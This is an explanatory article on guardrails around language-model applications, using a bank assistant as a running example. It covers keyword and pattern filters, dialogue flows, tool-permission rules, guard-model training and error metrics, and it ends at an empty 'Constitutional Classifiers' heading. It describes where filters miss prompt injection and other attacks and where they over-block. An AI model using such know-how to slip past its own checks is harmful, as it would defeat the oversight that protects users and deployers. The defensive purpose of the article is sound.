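# Guardrails for language model applications and the cost of keeping their rules current

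## What guardrails are and where they sit around a language model

A guardrail is a check outside a large language model that inspects the model's input, output or attempted actions and enforces a policy on them. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companies now build them into customer service, search and office software. A guardrail might stop a threatening message before the model reads it, or remove an account number from an answer. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail more formally as an algorithm that takes in objects, such as the model's input and output, and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk.

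The word is also used more loosely. *What are AI guardrails?*, a page published by IBM (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), counts cleaned training data, access controls and company governance as guardrails too. Engineers who build the layer usually mean filters that allow or block an input or output, as described in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026). This narrower sense has a practical advantage because anyone with labelled examples can count a filter's mistakes. A filter's rules normally start as a written policy, which defines what users and the model may and may not do and gives examples. The policy is divided into risk categories, each a named kind of harm or breach, such as hate speech or gambling facilitation.

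Safety training pursues a similar aim by changing the model itself. The developer trains the model to give acceptable answers and decline certain requests, which alters its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Adding, tightening or removing a guardrail doesn't change the weights. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with guardrails on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those guardrails lifted.

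Developers use both safety training and guardrails because either can fail. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this "defense in depth". The company trains its models to respond safely and adds separate layers that look for unsafe inputs and outputs. If a check on the input misses an unsafe request, the model may still decline it, and if the model complies, a check on the output may catch the answer.

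Guardrails let the deployer, the company that builds and runs an application on the model, control the application's behavior without retraining the model. A bank that rents a model over the internet usually cannot access its weights, and Dong and colleagues note that retraining a model against new attacks is expensive even for those who can. General safety training also does not cover the bank's own rules, such as a ban on discussing cryptocurrencies, because the model's other users may want to discuss them.

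### One request through a bank's assistant

*Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, from a manual by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice and cryptocurrencies. Suppose this bank's assistant can search the bank's help pages, read a customer's transactions and cancel card payments. A customer writes that a shop has charged her card twice, gives the full card number, asks the assistant to cancel the second payment, and asks whether she should put the money into bitcoin.

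An application can apply guardrails at five points as it handles a user's message. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, lists these points as input, dialogue, retrieval, tool calls and output, and notes that deployers check input and output most often.

An input check runs on the message before it reaches the model, and can mask the card number and flag the bitcoin question. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a commercial service that tests the message against all the configured policies in parallel. If any of them leads to a block, the service discards the model's output and sends the customer a preset message. For the bank, this means that blocking the bitcoin question also blocks a legitimate complaint about a double charge.

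Some of the bank's rules apply to the course of the dialogue, so no single message can break them on its own. For example, the bank may want the assistant to confirm the customer's identity before discussing a payment. Dialogue checks cover this case. According to NVIDIA's description, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), they determine whether to run an action, call the model for the next step or give a predefined response.

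Next the assistant searches the help pages and gives the model the best passages, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A check here can drop a passage, mask personal data in it, or test whether the passages are relevant to the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes such a test in an assistant for railway engineers. The software turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, computes how similar the lists are, and rejects the question if the average similarity is below 0.3. A low score can mean an off-topic question or a bad search result, and the check stops both. After the model writes its answer, the software compares it with the passages in the same way, using a stricter cut-off of 0.5.

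The model then proposes a tool call, a request for other software (here, the payment system) to act. One check can compare the payment and the amount with the customer's transactions before any money moves, and another can inspect what the payment system sends back. Deployers can easily leave tool calls unchecked. In OpenAI's toolkit for agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, with tools), input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the underlying model's, so tool calls go unscanned if the agent's guardrail has no control for them.

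The output check comes last, before the customer sees the answer. It can look for investment advice, another customer's data, or statements that the retrieved pages do not support. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes a filter for each.

Text that the user never typed can trigger a guardrail at any of these points. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns users that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, any of which can trigger a block.

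### What happens on a hit

Blocking, the bluntest response, stops the request or the answer and shows the customer a preset message. Redaction is milder because it removes only part of the text, such as a card number in a complaint, and lets the rest through. An input check may also rephrase a message before the model receives it, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*. Guardrails AI, an open-source toolkit that Dong and colleagues review, checks the model's answers. When an answer fails a check, the toolkit sends the model a corrective prompt and tests the new answer.

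In fallback, a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic does this with Fable 5 and shows the user a notice and the name of the model that replied. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. The method suits requests that are dangerous because the main model is unusually capable, such as requests for help finding software flaws. It would do little for the bank, which doesn't want any model to give bitcoin tips.

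Human review is a better fit for the payment. OpenAI's toolkit can pause a run before a sensitive tool call, save its state and resume once someone has approved or rejected the action. Microsoft also lets deployers of plain models annotate flagged content without blocking it, which helps when testing a new check on live traffic.

A sensible configuration for this message would mask the card number, hold the cancellation for approval, and answer the bitcoin question with a fixed sentence.

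### Three ways to build a check, and two kinds of trouble

An explicit rule is a condition that a person writes and ordinary software checks, such as a banned word, a pattern that matches card numbers or a permission to cancel payments below a certain amount. AWS's word filter blocks exact matches with a list the deployer supplies, which might include competitors' names.

A guard model is a trained classifier, usually a small language model, that labels text as allowed or not. It learns from examples, often thousands, that people have already labeled. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy behind those labels and has to infer it.

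A policy-reading model is a language model that receives the written policy with each request and judges the content against it, so the deployer can change the policy by editing its text. OpenAI acknowledges that this approach can be slow and require a lot of computing, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate.

The bank could use a rule for card numbers, a guard model for threats and abuse, and a policy-reading model for the subtle difference between explaining a savings account and recommending one.

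Harmful content and attacks on the application call for different checks. Harmful content is text that is damaging in itself, such as encouragement to self-harm. An attack is text meant to make the application disregard its instructions or reveal information it should keep private, and its wording may be polite. It can come from someone other than the user, through a document that the model retrieves. The field has no agreed way to classify attacks. Microsoft lists attacks by users and indirect attacks separately from hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. AWS makes "prompt attack" a category within its content filters. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Safety*, separate safety from security but count adversarial attacks under safety, reserving "security" for threats such as hacking and data breaches.

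The bitcoin question is harmless and honest, so it belongs to neither group, but the bank does not want its assistant to answer it. Such off-topic requests matter enough in finance to be one of the two problems covered in *Fence* (2026), which describes small guard models for internal financial applications. The other is prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text the model reads.

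### Counting the mistakes

A guardrail can fail by letting through content that breaks the policy (a miss, or false negative) or by blocking or rerouting allowed content (a false alarm, or false positive). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an example of a false alarm from June 2026, when the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a user from Fable 5 to a weaker model.

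Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages in a day, and 100 of them break the policy. These numbers are invented, but a deployer could see similar proportions.

| | Guardrail acts | Guardrail lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Allowed | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of policy-breaking messages that the guardrail catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of allowed messages that it wrongly stops, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Jawad and colleagues instead report the missed-attack rate (here 20%) and the benign pass rate (98%), which are 100% minus recall and 100% minus the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of the messages it stops that do break policy, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. About seven in ten of the customers it stops have therefore done nothing wrong, because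 allowed messages are so numerous that even a 2% error rate produces more wrong stops than correct ones. Accuracy, the share of all messages handled correctly, hides this problem, since this guardrail scores about 97.8% and one that never stopped anything would score 99%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the bank it is about 42%. On a test set of 100 bad and 100 good messages, the same guardrail, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would have a precision of 98% and an F1 of 88%, because a larger share of the messages are bad. A vendor's published F1 scores therefore depend on the mix of messages in its test sets. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, for example, gives its larger policy-reading model an F1 of 82.9% on a set of moderation examples from 2022 and 79.3% on ToxicChat, a benchmark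 built from users' questions to a chatbot. A bank can't work out from either score how many of its customers the model would wrongly stop.

Many guardrails return a score and act when it exceeds a threshold. (The railway assistant's checks measure similarity and act when it is too low.) Krantz and Jonker explain that a lower threshold catches more but also over-flags more, while a higher one lets more through. In the bank's case, a lower threshold might raise recall to 95% and the false-positive rate to 10%, which would mean 15 fewer misses and 792 more false alarms a day. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a miss does. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) recounts that the company judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that legitimate users would suffer.

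Some detectors do not offer a finely graded threshold and return only a yes or no, or a coarse severity level, as Jawad and colleagues observe. The labels can also mislead. On Microsoft's platform, the "Low" setting flags the most content because it covers everything of low severity and above, yet the company's table describes it as the least restrictive.

### From word lists to written policies

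Word filters are older than language models and remain in use. In 2022, OpenAI published a paper on moderation classifiers, along with examples that its 2025 report still uses as a test. Two more tools followed in 2023: NeMo Guardrails, for scripting checks and dialogue, and Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify both sides of a conversation. According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), guard models built on language models have since become the dominant approach to safety classification. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that outside developers can use with a policy they write themselves. Fortune (2025) noted that this appealed to companies because training their own classifier had been slow and potentially expensive.

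Policies have become easier to change, but someone still has to notice when they need changing, because a policy covers only the risks known when it was written. The bank's policy names investment advice and cryptocurrencies. If customers start asking the assistant how to bet on elections through a prediction market, the policy has no category for that, and a guardrail that enforces it correctly may let every such request through. Jawad and colleagues find that in current designs people write the policy prompt by hand and then freeze it, and that a trained classifier needs new labels and new training for each new policy or family of attacks. AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters without any action by the customer, and recommends that customers keep testing, but a vendor's update will not add the bank's missing category. The practical questions are how many requests get through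 before anyone notices, how much time, labour and computing it takes to close the gap, and how many customers are wrongly blocked as a result.

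## Writing explicit rules: keywords, patterns, dialogue flows and permissions

If customers start asking the bank's assistant how to bet on elections, the quickest fix is to write a rule, since that needs no training examples. The simplest rules match keywords. More complex ones check the format of a number, control the order of a conversation, or set which actions the assistant may take.

### Keyword lists

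For the election bets, the list might contain "prediction market", "betting odds" and the names of the largest betting sites. The software compares each message with the list, ignoring capitalization, and sends a fixed reply when it finds a match.

Even a keyword list takes some care to write. If the software matches parts of words, an entry for the cryptocurrency ether also matches "whether" and "together", so the bank will want to match only whole words. But then "bet" no longer covers "bets" or "betting", and someone has to add every form of the word in every language the customers use. Keyword lists are still widespread despite the upkeep, and providers are expected to maintain them under Chinese standards for generative AI services.

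The list also blocks messages regardless of why the customer used a word. A customer who writes "I never made this bitcoin purchase, please stop it" is reporting fraud, but a list that blocks the word "bitcoin" to stop requests for bitcoin tips blocks her message too. The bank could let a message through if it also contains "fraud" or "never made", but each exception is another guess about how people phrase things.

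### Patterns, checksums and validators

A pattern describes the shape of a piece of text. Programmers usually write it as a regular expression, a compact notation that most programming languages support. This one matches 16 digits with optional spaces or hyphens between them:

`\b(?:\d[ -]?){15}\d\b`

American Express numbers have 15 digits, so a real deployment needs a wider pattern. A bigger problem is that order references and tracking numbers can have 16 digits too.

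A checksum removes most of these false alarms. Card issuers choose the last digit of a card number so that the whole number passes a test called the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. For example, developers use the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. Its eight undoubled digits add up to 8, the seven doubled 1s add 14, and the doubled 4 adds 8, for a total of 30. The number therefore passes, and changing any single digit would make it fail. An arbitrary 16-digit number passes one time in ten, so the bank would mask about a tenth of its customers' order references instead of all of them.

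Deployers rarely have to write rules for detecting personal data themselves. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit, can use Presidio, an open-source detector of personal data. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference*, the deployer lists what to look for, such as card numbers, e-mail addresses and names, and can choose different items for inputs and outputs. Names are harder to detect because they have no format to test.

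Guardrails AI, the toolkit that sends failed answers back to the model for correction, packages its checks as validators. A validator is a named check with settings that passes or fails a piece of text. One validator might only test that a date has the right format, while another runs a trained classifier, so a deployer should check what is inside a validator before relying on it to behave like a fixed rule. NeMo Guardrails can also call these validators, and NVIDIA gives a sample configuration that tests inputs for toxic language, with a threshold of 0.5, and outputs for personal data.

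Patterns work much less well on ordinary sentences than on numbers. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) describes an engineer's pattern check against prompt injection. With a single pattern, the check took about 6 milliseconds and called no model. After he expanded it to 35 patterns, it blocked all four harmless requests he tried. These were about a Dungeons & Dragons character, putting a laptop into recovery mode, turning off a webcam filter and printing a configuration file. He picked them to show the problem, so they don't show how often it happens. The problem arises because people use phrases like "turn off the filter" about webcams as well as about safety systems. A small trained classifier let all four requests through, taking about 90 milliseconds each on his laptop.

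### Dialogue flows in NeMo Guardrails

Chatbots had rules about the order of a conversation long before language models. The ACL 2025 Tutorial (2025) on guardrails and dialogue gives the example of a flight-booking system with a checklist of required details. If a user has given a destination and a date, the system asks for the departure city and the number of passengers. These systems are predictable, but designers have to define every user intent in advance. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes them as rigid and laborious to update. The toolkit it presents keeps the scripted conversation and uses a language model to work out what the user means.

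The deployer writes the script in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python-like structure. For the cryptocurrency ban, the bank would first define a kind of user message and a reply:

```
define user ask about cryptocurrency
  "Should I buy bitcoin?"
  "Is ether a good investment?"
  "Which coin will go up this year?"

define bot decline cryptocurrency
  "I can't discuss cryptocurrencies, but I can help with your accounts."
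```

The phrase "ask about cryptocurrency" is a canonical form, a short standard paraphrase of what the user said. The three sentences below it are examples. The bank then writes the rule itself, called a flow, which specifies that `bot decline cryptocurrency` follows `user ask about cryptocurrency`. A flow can also run ordinary code, for example to look up whether a customer asking about a payment has confirmed her identity.

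Suppose a customer asks whether to put her savings into bitcoin. NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts* explains what happens next:

1. The software searches the deployer's example sentences for the five most similar to her message. It puts them into a prompt together with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current one, and asks the language model for the canonical form of her message. The model should answer "ask about cryptocurrency". It can also make up a canonical form that the deployer never defined.
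2. If a flow matches the canonical form, ordinary software reads the next step from the flow. If none matches, the software calls the language model again and asks it to propose a next step.
3. If the deployer has written a reply for that step, the software sends it word for word. Otherwise a third call to the model produces the reply.

The bitcoin question needs one call because the bank has supplied both the flow and the reply. A question that no flow covers needs three. In NVIDIA's tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a greeting with a flow and a fixed reply took 0.48 seconds and 524 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), while "What is the capital of France?", which had neither, took 1.79 seconds and 1,374 tokens. So most of the extra time and tokens go to ordinary questions that break no rule.

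Rebedea and colleagues put the delay and cost at about three times those of a normal call. The three calls must run one after another because each depends on the previous result. Deployers can instead ask for all three results in a single call. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports that this did about as well as separate calls in most cases with one of the older models. Deployers can also skip the model in the first step and use the canonical form of the most similar example.

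To measure accuracy, Rebedea and colleagues took a public set of banking questions sorted into 77 intents, turned each intent into a canonical form with a simple flow, and tested 231 messages, three per intent. The results depended heavily on the model and on how many example sentences it could draw on:

| Model | Examples per canonical form | Right canonical form | Right next step |
|---|---|---|---|
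| text-davinci-003 | all available | 77% | 83% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 | 65% | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 | 50% | 63% |
| llama2-13b-chat | all available | 76% | 78% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | all available | 38% | 45% |

The model gpt-3.5-turbo scored poorly partly because it tended to write its own canonical forms, which counted as wrong even if the meaning was close. When the software replaced an unknown form with the most similar one on the list, the model chose the right next step 73% of the time.

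Even the best model in this table took the wrong next step for about one message in six. That would be a poor result for a bank, though the test is harder than real traffic in one respect, because rare intents count as much as common ones. The models are also long out of date. Google's text-bison, which NVIDIA added in March 2024, chose the right next step 89% of the time, or 94% with the similarity matching. NVIDIA's table for dialogue flows has no newer model, and a current one would probably do better. The advice about examples is more likely to last, so a deployer who adds a rule for election bets should write at least three sample questions for it.

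The toolkit also has checks for harmful content, which ask a language model a yes-or-no question about the user's message or the assistant's answer. Rebedea and colleagues tried them on 100 harmful and 100 helpful prompts. On its own, text-davinci-003 declined 24% of the harmful ones. With both checks, the system stopped 97% of them and blocked 5% of the helpful ones. For gpt-3.5-turbo, which had more safety training, the checks raised the share of harmful prompts stopped from 93% to 99%.

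Despite these numbers, Rebedea and colleagues advise against using the toolkit "as a stand-alone solution, especially for safety-specific rails" (their term for guardrails). They recommend combining it with a model trained to decline harmful requests. NVIDIA's later results support the advice. In January 2024, the company tested a similar check, with a longer prompt, on the ToxicChat dataset, where 7% of the 10,165 messages were harmful. The check caught 85% of the harmful messages, but only 16% of the messages it flagged were harmful, and NVIDIA called the behaviour "overly defensive".

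NeMo Guardrails has changed a good deal since the paper. The latest version in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* is 0.24.1, and the toolkit now has two engines. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, only the older engine runs dialogue flows, while the newer one checks inputs, outputs and tool calls with less delay. NVIDIA's *Colang 2.0 Guide* still lists the second version of the Colang language as beta. Upgrades can also break working rules. Version 0.24.0 renamed some built-in actions, so deployers whose own flows called the old names had to edit those flows, even if the bank's policy hadn't changed.

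### Permissions on tool calls

When the assistant proposes to cancel a payment, it outputs structured data with the name of a tool and a set of values, such as a payment number. A permission rule compares these with what the bank allows, so the bank no longer has to interpret a sentence.

The most basic permission rules list tools by name. LiteLLM is a gateway that connects applications to many models, and its manual page *Tool Permission Guardrail* shows rules that allow or deny tools this way. Some of the rules use a wildcard to allow every tool whose name starts with a given prefix. This is convenient, but it also allows any tool later added with that prefix.

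NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes a stricter check. The deployer declares each tool along with a schema, a formal description of the values it accepts. The software blocks the request if the model names an undeclared tool, leaves out a required value or supplies one of the wrong type. It also blocks the request if the check itself fails with an error. The check never calls a language model. The feature is experimental, and if the deployer misspells the check's name in the configuration file, the toolkit switches to its older engine and skips the check, logging only a warning. The `require_iorails` setting turns this into an error, and a bank should use it.

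A schema can require that a payment number is a number. It can't establish whose payment it is. For that, the bank needs a rule that draws on its own records, and it could write one for a policy engine, a program that takes in facts about a request and returns a decision. The best known is Open Policy Agent, which companies already use to control access to servers and cloud systems. Open Policy Agent's *opa* (2026) lists version 1.13.2, from February 2026, and newer versions have followed. Its rules are in a language called Rego, and the bank's might look like this:

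```
package bank.tools

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "cancel_payment"
    input.session.identity_confirmed == true
    input.payment.customer_id == input.session.customer_id
    input.payment.amount <= 200
}
```

The second statement denies everything that no rule allows. The block below it allows a cancellation if the customer has confirmed her identity, the payment is hers, and the amount is at most 200. The bank's software must look up the payment's owner and amount in the bank's records and pass them to the engine. If it took them from the model's request, the rule would only check the model's description of the payment.

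tianpan.co's *Policy-as-Code for Agents* (2026), a post on an engineering blog, recommends placing Open Policy Agent in front of the gateway through which all tool calls pass, and says that the engine answers in well under a millisecond. The drawback is Rego itself, since a policy that looks simple in English can take a while to express. Amazon's Cedar is a newer and deliberately more limited language. It denies by default, a rule that forbids something always beats one that permits it, and the order of the rules makes no difference. That makes it easier to predict what a new rule will do to the existing ones. Since March 2026, Amazon has used Cedar in its Bedrock AgentCore service to check every tool call that an agent makes.

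### Repeatable results and quick changes

Keyword lists, patterns and permission rules always give the same result for the same input, so an engineer who gets a complaint about a blocked message can reproduce the block, find the rule responsible and correct it.

This also makes each rule easy to test alone. The bank can write a dozen sample requests for the payment rule, including one for exactly 200 and one for a stranger's payment, and run them after every edit. Developers can test Open Policy Agent rules separately from the rest of the application, according to *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* in the manual for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. If the rules are hosted on a running policy server, developers can also change them without releasing a new version of the application. Since version 0.22.0, NeMo Guardrails has let developers test a configuration with a fake model instead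 of a real one, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for that release.

A new rule, even a badly written one, takes effect as soon as the software loads it. For the election bets, that could be minutes after the bank agrees on the wording, although staff still need time to find the gap and settle the wording.

Dialogue flows have these advantages only in part, because a language model decides which canonical form a message gets. Rebedea and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero for this step, which makes its answers more repeatable. But if the bank switches models, the messages that trigger a flow may change. In the banking test, with identical flows, 83% of next steps were correct with one model and 45% with another. A test with a fake model won't reveal this, so the bank should rerun its sample questions on the real model whenever that model changes.

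### When harmful and harmless requests look the same

The main objection to rules is that they react to surface features of a request, which harmful and harmless requests can share. The customer reporting a fraudulent bitcoin purchase is one example. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) makes the same argument about the actions of AI agents. An engineer may read a stored password to repair a failing service, and a thief may read it with exactly the same command. A rule that checks only the command must either block both or allow both.

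In June 2026, Yang, an independent researcher, tested whether adding rules would make the AgentTrust software more accurate. AgentTrust checks each action before an agent carries it out and gives one of four verdicts: allow, warn, send to a human for review, or block. Its 170 existing rules gave the right verdict on 95% of 630 actions of a familiar kind, but on only 48% of 189 new, realistic actions. Yang then used separate development examples to write more rules for cloud services, container systems and software build pipelines, which raised accuracy on the same 189 actions to 56%.

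The gains were very uneven. These are the shares of correct verdicts in six of the eight categories, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison:

| Category | Original rules | With the extra rules | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identities and secrets | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Network traffic | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Build pipelines | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |
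| Monitoring | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| All eight categories | 48% | 56% | 85% |

Yang concludes that rules cannot handle threats that depend on meaning, however much work goes into them, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. The extra rules covered cloud services, containers and build pipelines, so it isn't very surprising that they didn't help with database queries. Yang's table also lists network traffic and build pipelines as categories that depend on meaning, and both improved by more than ten points. With 189 actions in eight categories, a single action can move a category's score by about four points.

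The extra rules also had a benefit that the overall accuracy doesn't show. They reduced the share of dangerous actions that were neither blocked nor reviewed from 53% to 33%. They added no false alarms, though the false alarm rate was already high, at 22% of harmless actions.

The test does show convincingly how badly rules can do on cases their author didn't have in mind. A deployer who tests rules only on familiar examples won't anticipate a drop like this one, from 95% to 48%.

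Yang instead proposes using a language model to read each action and judge its purpose. Three strong models from two companies scored between 84% and 85% on the 189 actions. On the 630 familiar ones, however, the rules beat every model working alone. The best result, 98%, came from combining the rules with a model that could only make their verdicts stricter. Yang therefore keeps the rules and uses the model to suggest new ones whenever it finds a danger with a fixed, recognisable form.

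The general argument applies only to rules that check nothing but the text of a request, and a permission rule can use other facts. "Cancel payment 4417" is the same text whether the payment belongs to the customer or to a stranger, but the bank's rule handles both cases correctly because it looks up the owner. Rules for amount limits and required data formats can also match the policy exactly, because in all these cases the policy itself is a condition on recorded facts.

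The rule will still be exact only about what it covers. If the assistant misunderstands the customer and tries to cancel the wrong one of her two payments, the rule will allow it, since both are hers and both are under the limit. This is a reason to show her the payment and ask for confirmation. The bank needs a model to enforce its ban on investment advice, because it can't determine from any record whether an answer counts as such advice.

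## Training a classifier to recognise harmful content

To enforce its ban on investment advice, the bank could train a guard model. It would collect answers that do and don't give advice, label them, and adjust a small language model until its classifications match the labels. Meta trained Llama Guard this way in 2023, and many later guard models are variations on it.

### How Meta built Llama Guard

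In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta began with six risk categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. They also wrote a short guideline for each, because a category's name doesn't fully specify what counts as a breach. Under the self-harm guideline, for example, a supportive reply to someone who wants to hurt themselves is still a breach if it doesn't link to health resources.

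The researchers took opening messages from conversations Anthropic had collected for its own safety research. One of Meta's models wrote replies, some helpful and some refusals. Meta's red team, the staff who attack the company's models to find weaknesses, labelled each message and reply as safe or unsafe and assigned a category. This produced 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters for training and the rest for testing. The categories were uneven, with 3,915 messages about criminal planning and only 89 about self-harm. Llama Guard's published score on self-harm messages is therefore based on roughly 22 examples, a quarter of the 89.

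The researchers then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which means they trained it further on examples of one task. They went through the training examples about once, on a single machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). Each example contained the categories with their guidelines, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The correct output was "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. In some examples, the researchers deleted the category that the message violated and changed the label to "safe", which taught the model to consider only the categories listed in the example.

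The score comes from the first word of the output. A language model gives every possible next token a number and converts these numbers into probabilities, so the software can simply read off the probability of "unsafe". Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, do the same with the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Does this content promote violence?". If the model gives the two words the numbers z_yes and z_no, then

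score = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

With z_yes = 2.0 and z_no = 0.5, the score is 0.82. A guardrail would act on that score if its threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.9. The method is fast because the model produces only one token. The bank would have to test thresholds on its own labelled messages, though, because a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of such messages break the policy.

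Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service using the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On Meta's test messages, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's service 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service 0.856. Each classifier did better on the examples its own company had labelled, as one would expect when two companies define harmful content differently.

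### Harmless examples close to the boundary

About half of the messages in Llama Guard's data were safe, but the researchers didn't write them to resemble the unsafe ones. A classifier trained on such data can learn to react to particular words, as a keyword list does, and a keyword list costs less. If most of the bank's examples containing "bitcoin" are requests for tips, the classifier may also flag a customer who reports a fraudulent bitcoin purchase.

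The remedy is to add harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model for user messages, made by the company Astroware AI. Such examples make up 47.9% of its training data, harmful messages make up 35.0%, and the rest are ordinary requests. For each narrow kind of harm, the developers listed the words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that a classifier would most easily confuse with the harm. Under arson, the shared words include "accelerant", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation. A language model then wrote pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, with the same topic and vocabulary. The bank could pair "Is now a good time to buy bonds?" with "What happens when a bond matures?"

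Safe training examples can also make a classifier miss harmful content if they have no unsafe counterparts. Astroware found this while building its next guard model, which checks the assistant's answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an early experiment in which the company relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false-positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the classifier had started to treat whole topics as safe. Astroware now pairs every safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same question.

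The twins also have to come from the same language model, or the classifier can tell them apart by writing style. In an early round with twins from different models, the classifier's accuracy on pairs it hadn't seen rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six public tests rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of this gap to writing style.

### The open guard models of 2026

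Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories and works in eight languages, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text and runs on a single GPU, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Its categories come from the industry group MLCommons, and NVIDIA notes one addition, the abuse of tools that run code. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of safety in Arabic, Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning a model and then training it on Llama Guard 3's data, with extra images and languages.

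Many newer guard models are smaller than Llama Guard 4, and their developers use far more examples than Meta did in 2023. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) presents a typical one, which comes in a full and a small version. Here it is next to the original Llama Guard and the models from Astroware and Calvi and colleagues:

| Guard model | Parameters | Languages | Kinds of harm | Training examples |
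|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 7 billion | English | 6 | about 10,500 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 or 8 billion | 25 | 28 | 2.8 million |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 or 4 billion | 46 | 29 | 1.2 million |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | English | 29 | 0.6 million |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | tested in at least 28 | 73 | 54.1 million |

Shieldstral's 54.1 million examples include many repeated texts, because Calvi and colleagues often pair the same text with several questions. A threat of arson, for example, is a "yes" for violence and a "no" for a neighbouring category. Qwen3Guard, another Alibaba family, has the widest language coverage, at 119 languages, and its models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

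Language models now write and label much of the training data. Alibaba's researchers used both ordinary models and models with their safety training removed to write safe and unsafe answers to collected prompts. One large model labelled each example and explained the label, and a more capable model checked the result. The researchers found that their public sources differed on what counts as unsafe, and removed some of the examples with conflicting labels, which made up about a tenth of the data.

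People still write and label some of the training data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), the documentation for a guard model with 4 billion parameters, describes a mix of human and machine labels. NVIDIA generated examples to fill gaps in the human-labelled data, such as the shortage of harmless requests that lead to harmful answers. The model supports 12 languages, but people wrote all the human prompts in English, and NVIDIA used Google Translate for the other languages. PolyGuard, an academic guard model, also got its training set through translation. *Opir* (2026) puts that set at 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. Translation is a cheap way to cover many languages, but a translated English threat may not sound much like the threats people write in Thai or Hungarian.

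Unlike Llama Guard, which reads a finished answer, HaloGuard 2.0 scores every token as the assistant writes it, so the application can stop an answer halfway. It acts if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. To train it, Lenin and colleagues marked where each unsafe answer becomes harmful, labelled the tokens before that point safe and the rest unsafe, and gave extra weight to the tokens around it.

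With 0.8 billion parameters, HaloGuard 2.0 averages an F1 of 83.6% on six public tests of answers, against 68.9% for Llama Guard 4, which is 15 times larger. The comparison somewhat overstates HaloGuard's advantage, because Lenin and colleagues chose part of its training data by looking at its mistakes on those same six tests. They kept the test texts out of the training data, but the model still received extra training on the kinds of question in the tests.

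### Constitutional Classifiers
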